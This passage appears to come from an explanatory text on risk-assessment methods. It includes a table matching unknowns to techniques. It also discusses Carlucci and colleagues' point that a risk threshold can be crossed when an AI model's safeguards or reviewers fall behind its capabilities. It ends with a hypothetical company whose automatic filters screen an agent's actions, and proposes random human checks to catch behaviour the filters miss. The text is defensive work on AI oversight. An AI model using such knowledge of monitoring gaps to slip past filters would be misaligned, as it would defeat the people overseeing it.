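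Carlucci and colleagues also describe the hazard that safeguards may not match a model's capabilities. The relevant threshold then moves with the gap between capabilities and safeguards. A company could cross it without releasing a better model, for example by giving an existing one more access or by letting its reviewers fall behind. An assessment that reports only the model's test scores would not show this.

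### Choosing a method

The methods address different gaps in knowledge, and using the wrong one can produce a precise answer to a question that doesn't matter.

| What is unknown | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How likely a path is within a trusted model | Rare-event simulation |
| Whether a local disaster could reach everyone | The three questions about extinction |
| Which working controls could fail together | STPA |
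| The size of a known quantity with little data | Expert elicitation |
| Why competent models disagree | Comparison with shared inputs |
| Whether an important mechanism is missing | Broad measurement and bounding calculations |

The last gap, mechanisms that nobody has imagined, is the hardest to close. A bounding calculation can sometimes rule one out, and critical slowing down may hint that a system is losing stability. Otherwise, researchers depend on continuing to take measurements without a particular hypothesis, including in unusual places and conditions, and on keeping the readings that look wrong.

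The same applies to AI systems in use. In Carlucci and colleagues' imaginary company, automatic filters examine an agent's actions and people study only a minority of cases in depth. If people also regularly checked a random sample of the actions that the filters had passed, the company might find behaviour that the filters' designers had not thought of.
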